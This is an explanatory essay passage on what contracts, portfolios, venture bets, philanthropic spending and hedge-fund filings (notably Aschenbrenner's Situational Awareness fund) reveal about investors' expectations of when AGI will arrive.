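Even a confirmed AGI trigger would reveal little about Amazon's timeline. The contract let Amazon buy the shares at any time, at a fixed price that works out at about $688 each. If AGI had made them worth $2,000, Amazon would have bought them without being forced to. Being forced to buy would have cost Amazon money only if OpenAI reached the milestone and the shares were still worth less than $688.

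OpenAI had more to lose from an early arrival of AGI. If its shares tripled in value before Amazon bought the remaining 50.9 million, OpenAI would have to sell $105 billion of shares for $35 billion. A laboratory nearly certain of such a rise by 2028 should have been reluctant to offer these terms, unless it badly needed the money or the partnership. The terms are therefore mild evidence that OpenAI was not nearly certain of one, though any sale of shares at a fixed price is evidence of the same kind.

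The 2028 deadline doesn't imply a forecast of AGI either, because a public offering would also have triggered the payment. Suppose the hidden milestone was AGI, the two events were independent, and OpenAI wanted an 82 per cent chance that Amazon would have to pay by the deadline. A 10 per cent chance of AGI and an 80 per cent chance of a public offering would be enough, and so would a 50 per cent chance of AGI and a 64 per cent chance of an offering.

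Amazon has since paid in full. *Amazon Completes $50 Billion Investment in OpenAI* (PYMNTS) reports that Amazon invested $15 billion in the first quarter of 2026, $13.7 billion in the second and $21.3 billion after 30 June. OpenAI hadn't gone public, and Amazon gave no reason for paying. *500亿美元投资都完成，亚马逊持股OpenAI5%，此前已投Anthropic* (张) cites a Financial Times report that OpenAI had met neither condition, and that Amazon agreed to invest the full amount only after OpenAI renegotiated its contract with Microsoft. The payment is therefore not evidence that OpenAI had secretly reached AGI.

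Amazon could have kept its money until the end of 2028 while retaining the right to buy at the February price. At an interest rate of 5 per cent, paying the $35 billion more than two years early cost it about $4 billion. It may have paid early because OpenAI needed the money sooner and was a large customer. Amazon announced in February that OpenAI had agreed to expand its cloud contract by $100 billion over eight years and to use about 2 gigawatts of capacity based on Amazon's own chips. A company could want to support such a customer whatever it thought about AGI.

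### What 2030 and 2032 show

Since October 2025, Microsoft's licence through 2032 has explicitly covered models built after AGI. Microsoft evidently thought AGI by 2032 was possible enough to mention. But it may have given up very little to get this wording, so it could have put the probability at 5 per cent or 95 per cent. The October rule that access to research methods would end in 2030, or earlier if the panel verified AGI, is similarly weak evidence.

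Contracts need an end date even when nobody expects anything unusual to happen then. The April amendment left the licence's 2032 end date unchanged, although the companies renegotiated almost all the terms around it, so any change in their AGI timelines that spring didn't affect that date.

The cap on payments may be better evidence of Microsoft's expectations than either date. Without a cap, Microsoft's 20 per cent share would bring it $200 billion for every $1 trillion of OpenAI revenue. If Microsoft had been confident that AGI would bring OpenAI trillions of dollars before 2030, it should have demanded a great deal in return for accepting a cap. However, it would still have gained as a shareholder, and the undisclosed cap may be high enough to allow for very fast growth.

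The prices a company would pay to extend a contract would be more useful for inferring its timelines than the contract's end date. Suppose Microsoft would pay $10 billion to extend a licence from 2030 to 2032, but only $1 billion to extend it again to 2034. Discounting at 10 per cent a year would only lower the second price to about $8.3 billion, so Microsoft would have to expect the licence to lose most of its value in the early 2030s. It might expect AGI by then, or just better models from OpenAI's competitors.

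## When does funding reflect diversification instead of a belief about timing?

Most people who own part of an AI company have never had to think about AGI, unlike Microsoft, whose contract with OpenAI mentioned it. Someone whose pension is in a fund that tracks the whole stock market owns shares in Microsoft, Nvidia and Alphabet, perhaps without knowing it. Such a fund diversifies, meaning it spreads money over many possible outcomes, so investing in it requires no opinion about when AGI will arrive.

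### Holding the market

An investor with no view on AI timelines can hold every company in proportion to its market value. If listed companies are worth $100 trillion and AI companies account for $20 trillion of that, the investor puts 20 per cent into AI. If AI shares then double in price and other shares don't change, AI rises to 33 per cent of the portfolio without the investor trading. Index funds invest huge sums this way. Once an index includes Anthropic, every fund that tracks it has to buy Anthropic shares, whatever its managers think about AGI.

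Only a departure from the market's proportions is evidence of what a particular investor believes. Even then, the right amount to hold depends on risk as well as expected return. In the standard model, an investor who puts a share w of their wealth into AI gains wμ a year on average, where μ is the return they expect above that of a safe asset. The risk counts against this by ½γw²σ², where γ is risk aversion and σ is volatility, the standard deviation of yearly returns. The difference is largest when

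w = μ / (γσ²).

With an expected excess return of 10 per cent, volatility of 60 per cent and risk aversion of 3, the share is 0.10/(3 × 0.36), or about 9 per cent. The table changes one input at a time.

| Input | Lower value | Share in AI | Higher value | Share in AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected excess return | 5% | 5% | 20% | 19% |
| Volatility | 40% | 21% | 80% | 5% |
| Risk aversion | 1.5 | 19% | 6 | 5% |

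Two investors who expect the same return can therefore differ fourfold in what they hold, simply because one expects a bumpier ride.

The rule can also be used to infer an investor's expectations from their holdings. If the market's 20 per cent would suit an investor who shared the market's expectations, holding 25 per cent implies that the investor expects an extra return of 0.05 × 3 × 0.36, or 5.4 percentage points a year. If clear signs of AGI within a year would double the price of AI shares, and their absence would leave it unchanged, the investor puts the chance of such signs 5.4 percentage points higher than the market does. This is a modest disagreement for a portfolio that looks heavily tilted towards AI.

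Departures can also have nothing to do with beliefs. An engineer at Alphabet who is paid partly in shares already depends on AI financially, and so has good reason to hold fewer AI shares elsewhere. A founder may keep far too much of their wealth in one company to avoid a tax bill.

### Venture funds and their long shots

A venture fund can sensibly buy shares in a laboratory that it expects to fail. If success would return a hundred times the investment and failure would return nothing, a 3 per cent chance of success is enough to triple the fund's money on average.

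A fund that made only one such bet would usually lose everything, so it makes many. With 30 equal cheques, a single success returns 3.3 times the fund. If each company has an independent 3 per cent chance of success, the fund has a 40 per cent chance of no successes. With 100 companies, that chance falls to about 5 per cent. The managers may therefore be fairly confident that at least one company will succeed while doubting each one.

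A 3 per cent chance of a hundredfold return is still an optimistic estimate. The venture firm Correlation Ventures examined more than 21,000 American financings from 2004 to 2013 and found that about 65 per cent returned less than the money invested, about 4 per cent returned at least tenfold, and only 0.4 per cent returned at least fiftyfold. An investor who sincerely makes that estimate therefore thinks the company is much more promising than a typical start-up, but the reason could be good software and have nothing to do with AGI.

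The argument also gets weaker as companies grow. A hundredfold return on Safe Superintelligence at $32 billion would make it worth $3.2 trillion, about twice Anthropic's value at its public offering. A hundredfold return on Anthropic at $1.5 trillion would make it worth $150 trillion, which is more than the world produces in a year. If a fund can hope for at most a tenfold return on Anthropic and wants to triple its money on average, it needs a 30 per cent chance of that tenfold return. Investors with the same target therefore need more confidence to make large late investments than small early ones.

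### Owning the rivals too

Some of the largest investors in AI own parts of laboratories that compete with each other.

| Investor | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | More than $13 billion by October 2025 | Up to $5 billion agreed in November 2025, and more shares at the 2026 offering |
| Nvidia | $30 billion agreed in February 2026 | Up to $10 billion agreed in November 2025, and more shares at the 2026 offering |
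| Amazon | $50 billion agreed in February 2026 | $8 billion by November 2024 |

Venture firms also invest in competing AI labs. Andreessen Horowitz and Sequoia already owned shares in OpenAI when they joined Safe Superintelligence's first $1 billion round in September 2024.

An investor with stakes in several laboratories gains if any of them succeeds, so it needs a view of the sector more than of any one company. If Nvidia's managers think that somebody will build AGI by 2035, they needn't decide whether OpenAI will do it in 2029 or Anthropic in 2034. Supply contracts spread the risk further. Wachter and Wachter list commitments by Anthropic to use 5 gigawatts of Amazon's own chips and by OpenAI to use 2, so Amazon has both laboratories as customers whatever happens to its shareholdings.

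The second stake can be even weaker evidence of the investor's beliefs about timing than the first, because it partly insures the first. A company with a large holding in OpenAI might pay $5 billion for a stake in a rival that would be worth $40 billion if the rival won. Taken alone, the purchase breaks even if the rival has a 12.5 per cent chance of winning. But the rival's victory would probably hurt the OpenAI stake, and a dollar might then be worth twice as much to the company. Under the threshold rule with m equal to 2, a 6.7 per cent chance is enough to justify the purchase.

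An investor who agrees to back only one laboratory gives up the protection of diversification. In October 2024, Reuters reported that OpenAI had asked investors in its new funding round not to back five rivals, including Anthropic and Safe Superintelligence. Accepting this condition shows more confidence in OpenAI than buying the same shares without it. It is weaker evidence about the investor's AI timelines, since an investor can be sure which laboratory will win without knowing when.

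### Buying AI shares as insurance

People may also buy AI shares because they fear AI. For example, a programmer might have to halve their spending if AI took their job. With risk aversion of 3, an extra dollar would then be worth eight times as much to them. If AI shares would triple in value in that case and lose half their value otherwise, an investor who valued a dollar equally in both cases would buy them only if they thought the chance of AI taking the job was above 20 per cent. The programmer would make a small purchase if they thought the chance was above about 3 per cent. They could therefore buy the shares even if they thought AI would almost certainly come late and hoped that it would.

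Such purchases raise the price of AI shares in Chen's model, where a leap in AI cuts the typical household's consumption by a quarter. The table shows the ratio of share prices to yearly dividends for different yearly probabilities of that leap.

| Yearly chance of a leap | Chance within 30 years | AI shares | Other shares | AI relative to others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 3% | 10.4 | 9.8 | 1.1 |
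| 0.5% | 14% | 15.5 | 11.1 | 1.4 |
| 1% | 26% | 26.5 | 13.3 | 2.0 |

Most of the gap exists because investors pay more for AI shares as insurance against the leap. With the same numbers, but with a dollar equally valuable whether or not the leap happens, Chen's equations give AI shares a price only about 1.2 times that of others when the yearly chance of the leap is 1 per cent. AI shares still cost more because their dividends would grow faster.

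The household in Chen's model doesn't have to welcome AI either. In one extension, a very cautious household would give up 1 per cent of its consumption for ever to stop AI, even though a leap that benefits it is more than twice as likely as one that harms it. (Chen notes that the formal result behind this example holds only if one leaves out the risk of extinction.)

However, the shares may not pay when their owners need them. If a fifth of leaps end in extinction, the ratio of 2.0 in the table falls to 1.7. The profits may also go to companies whose shares the public can't buy, including companies that don't exist yet. Chen's model depends on this restriction, because a household that could buy all the private stakes would be fully insured, and most of the premium on listed shares would disappear. Anthropic's public offering should have reduced the problem a little, since the public can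 now buy shares in a leading laboratory.

Savers could also choose the wrong listed companies. The fund manager Leopold Aschenbrenner thinks Nvidia will lose its advantage over competitors on the way to superintelligence. If he is right, a programmer who bought Nvidia shares as insurance could lose both their job and their savings as AI advances.

Chen's numbers are also very sensitive to how bad the leap is for the household. If the leap halves the household's consumption while output rises tenfold, the hedge becomes so valuable that no finite price for AI shares balances supply and demand. This suggests the model shouldn't be used for extreme cases.

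### Donors who fund several timelines

Philanthropic funders face a similar problem, though they don't seek a profit. Some AI safety grants, such as those for emergency planning for the next generation of models, help only if AI comes soon. Others, such as those for training new researchers, may take ten years to produce results. A funder who supports both might be unsure when AI will arrive, or might have run out of good projects of one kind.

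In *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2016), Holden Karnofsky, then executive director of Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), estimated at least a 10 per cent chance of transformative AI within 20 years, meaning AI that would change the world at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution. Open Philanthropy made the risks of AI a priority partly on that basis. Its grants would have made sense even if Karnofsky had thought there was a 90 per cent chance that such AI would arrive after 2036 or never. In *Worldview Diversification*, published the same year, he argued for backing several plausible outlooks at once, because putting everything behind one would bring rapidly diminishing returns.

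Karnofsky was writing about broad ethical and practical outlooks, but the argument works for timelines too. Let p be the chance that AI comes early, and x the share of the budget that goes to projects for that case. If doubling the money for either kind of project always adds the same amount of good, the funder should maximise

p ln(x) + (1 − p) ln(1 − x),

and the best x is simply p. A funder who sees a 30 per cent chance of early AI spends 30 per cent of the budget on it. If returns diminish more slowly, with the good done rising as the square root of the money, the same belief leads to a share of only about 16 per cent.

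Other donors' spending can distort the inference much more. Imagine that this funder has $100 million and that other donors have already given $20 million to projects for early AI and $180 million to projects for late AI. If the funder wants 30 per cent of the combined $300 million to go to projects for early AI, it has to give them $70 million. An outsider who saw 70 per cent of the funder's grants go to these projects might conclude that it expected AI soon, even though it thought early AI less likely than not.

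How fast a foundation spends its endowment may be better evidence. Suppose AI has a constant yearly chance h of arriving and making further grants useless, and the funder discounts the future for other reasons at a yearly rate δ. If the good done each year again rises with the logarithm of spending, the funder does best by spending a fraction δ + h of the endowment each year, whatever return the endowment earns. A foundation with a δ of 1 per cent that spends 6 per cent a year is then acting as if AI had a 5 per cent chance of arriving each year, which gives a median wait of about 14 years.

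Tristan Cook and Guillaume Corlouer used a richer model in *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work* (2022). They tentatively concluded that funders as a group should spend at least 5 per cent of their capital a year on reducing risks from AI, and in some cases up to 35 per cent. They put the actual rate at no more than 3 per cent. But slow spending doesn't necessarily mean that funders expect long timelines, because they may lack good applicants or the staff to assess them.

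A foundation's investments should be interpreted separately from its grants. If its donations would do more good in a world where AI advances quickly, it has a reason to own AI shares, which would make it richer in that world. This reason applies even if it doesn't think the market underestimates AI. A foundation whose founder's fortune came from an AI company already has plenty of exposure to AI, so it may sell AI shares even if it expects AGI within five years.

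### When investors concentrate

Diversification is a weaker explanation when investors borrow or sell their other assets to buy AI shares. The table gives the yearly excess return that such an investor would have to expect under the portfolio rule, with volatility still at 60 per cent.

| Share of wealth in AI | Risk aversion 3 | Risk aversion 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 11% | 4% |
| 50% | 54% | 18% |
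| 100% | 108% | 36% |
| 200%, half of it borrowed | 216% | 72% |

Anyone in the last row must be extremely optimistic, very tolerant of risk, or using someone else's money. Hedge-fund managers often keep about 20 per cent of their investors' profits and don't repay losses, so they may take risks they would avoid with their own savings.

Borrowing to invest is also evidence of a belief about timing, because a borrower can't always wait. An investor who holds $2 of shares for every $1 of their own money loses two-thirds of that money when prices fall by a third, and the lender may then force a sale. Borrowing this much makes sense only for someone who expects prices to rise before they fall far. But that is a belief about how other investors will behave over the next year or two, and it can be wrong even if AGI arrives when the investor expects.

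A portfolio can also become concentrated without anyone deciding that it should. If a holding that makes up 5 per cent of a portfolio rises fifteenfold while everything else stays flat, it ends up as 44 per cent of the total. Keeping it is a choice, but a less deliberate one than borrowing to buy it.

Few purchases reveal as much about when an investor expects something to happen as options do, because options expire. A call option gives its owner the right to buy a share at a fixed price until a set date. For example, a one-year option might cost $5 and a three-year option $12, with each paying $60 if AI progress sends the share price soaring before it expires, and nothing otherwise. An investor who buys the one-year option must think there is at least an 8 per cent chance of a surge within the year. By passing over the three-year option, they also show that they think there is less than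 a 12 per cent chance of the surge coming in the second or third year, since otherwise the extra $7 would be worth paying.

Investors with longer timelines have trouble finding options that expire late enough. A commenter on the forum post *In hindsight, the answer here was "buy NVIDIA call options"* wanted to bet on AI with calls that expire in the late 2030s. Exchanges don't usually offer these, so someone with that view would probably have to buy ordinary shares, and their portfolio would look much like anyone else's.

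### One fund's filings

Aschenbrenner has stated when he expects superintelligence, and his hedge fund, Situational Awareness, has public records of its holdings. In a letter to investors on 24 November 2026, he predicted superintelligence in 2028, according to Dina's *Aschenbrenner investor letter sees ‘full-on superintelligence in 2028’* (2026). 凤凰网's *巨亏65%后，“AI股神”发167页信押注2028超级智能与万亿AI收入* (2026) reports his prediction that Claude would fully automate half of Anthropic's research and development by June 2027 and 95 per cent by November 2027, though he concedes that he assumed the curve behind these figures rather than fitting it to data. He also argues that American share prices allow for only 0.3 to 0.6 times a normal year's progress. The Economist's *Leopold Aschenbrenner’s letter is wacky—and important* (2026) presents the letter as an example of how far Silicon Valley and Wall Street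 have diverged.

The public records are much harder to interpret than the letter. American investment managers with at least $100 million in certain listed securities must report them on Form 13F within 45 days after the end of each quarter, as Seward & Kissel's *2026 SKRC Compliance Calendar Weeklies Feb 17* (2026) explains.

| Holdings on | Reported total | Main contents |
|---|---|---|
| 31 March 2026 | $13.7 billion | $3.9 billion of shares, $8.5 billion of put options, $1.4 billion of call options |
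| 30 June 2026 | $20.2 billion | Mostly shares |
| 30 September 2026 | $1.6 billion | $440 million of shares in the cloud company SharonAI, and about $1 billion of call options |

The March total could easily mislead, because more than 60 per cent of it consisted of put options that would gain value if chip shares fell. According to *Every Position in Leopold Aschenbrenner's Q1 2026 13F* (2026), these options covered nearly every major AI chip company. The data site Arkolith lists them separately as a bearish bet. They might equally have protected the fund's other AI holdings against a general fall, and the form doesn't show which purpose they served.

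The fund had sold most of its June holdings by the time they became public, so the portfolio that *Situational Awareness' 13F Reveals an $11 Billion AI Bet That Unraveled* (Richmond, 2026) described in mid-August no longer existed. Banks had demanded more collateral for the fund's borrowing when AI shares fell in July, according to Hedgeweek's *Situational Awareness loses 65% in Q3 after leveraged AI bets unravel*. 华尔街见闻, citing the Financial Times, reports that the fund sold about $16 billion of listed shares to the investment firm Citadel within 24 hours.

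The reported holdings of Leopold Aschenbrenner's AI fund fell by 92 per cent between June and September. Beren (2026), in *Leopold Aschenbrenner's AI Fund Cut Its Reported Holdings 92% in One Quarter*, suggests that this may not be a retreat, and the letter to investors supports that reading. Anyone who inferred Aschenbrenner's beliefs from the holdings would have concluded that he had lost faith in AI, a week before his investors read in that letter that superintelligence was two years away.

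The form also leaves out the fund's largest known bet, a stake in Anthropic. The fund bought the stake in early 2025, although Fortune (2026) described it in March as betting on listed companies rather than private start-ups. 凤凰网 reports that the investment has since risen about fifteenfold. The fund kept roughly $5 billion of Anthropic shares through the July sale, three times the total value of the holdings on its September form. Anthropic is now a listed company, so if the fund still owns most of those shares at the end of December, its reported holdings will jump in February without any new purchases.

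Form 13F also leaves out private companies, most shares bought on foreign exchanges, short positions (bets that a share will fall), and how much a fund has borrowed. 虎嗅网's *前OpenAI研究员阿申布伦纳：AI已开始加速自身研发，2028年或迎来超级智能* (2026), for example, reports bets on the memory makers SK Hynix and Kioxia, on the private computing company Fluidstack, and against software companies.

The form's most serious limitation for inferring timelines is that it gives neither an option's expiry date nor the price at which its owner can buy the shares. It also reports the value of the shares covered, which is usually far more than the option cost. 金融界's *“AI股神”Leopold旗下基金最新持仓公布* (2026) reports that two-thirds of the September total was in call options on the power supplier Bloom Energy, the cloud company Nebius and two memory-chip investments. If those options cost 15 per cent of the value of the shares, the fund had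 about $160 million of its roughly $10 billion in assets at stake in them. They would be a bet on the next few months if they expire in early 2027, but would fit the letter's schedule much better if they expire in 2028.

The companies in the fund's portfolio aren't evidence for a 2028 timeline either. SharonAI, Bloom Energy and the memory makers profit from data centre construction, which could continue for years without superintelligence. Situational Awareness says on its website only that AI will dominate market returns "over the next decade", and its holdings are equally consistent with that claim and with the letter.

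The fund's borrowing was better evidence of urgency, but it has stopped borrowing and suspended short selling, according to Dina. "Volatility, yes; existential risk, even if we are totally wrong, never," Aschenbrenner wrote. His timeline is as short as ever, but the fund has become more cautious because it nearly failed. Information about the new portfolio also goes out of date quickly. Hedgeweek's *Situational Awareness rebuilt AI exposure ahead of October selloff* reports that SharonAI's shares fell 58 per cent in October, but nobody outside the fund knows whether it still owned them then.

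### Telling diversification from conviction

Someone who could see an investor's full accounts could ask:

- Did the investor buy more AI than its share of the market, or did the price of what they already owned go up?
- Would they lose their job, their main business or another large holding if AI arrived early? If so, they may be buying insurance.
- Do they also own the company's rivals, or have they agreed not to?
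- What did they give up to invest? Borrowed money and the sale of a home are stronger evidence than spare cash, provided the investor bears the losses personally.
- How much would they lose if AGI came three years later than they say they expect? If the answer is very little, the investment is poor evidence for the date.
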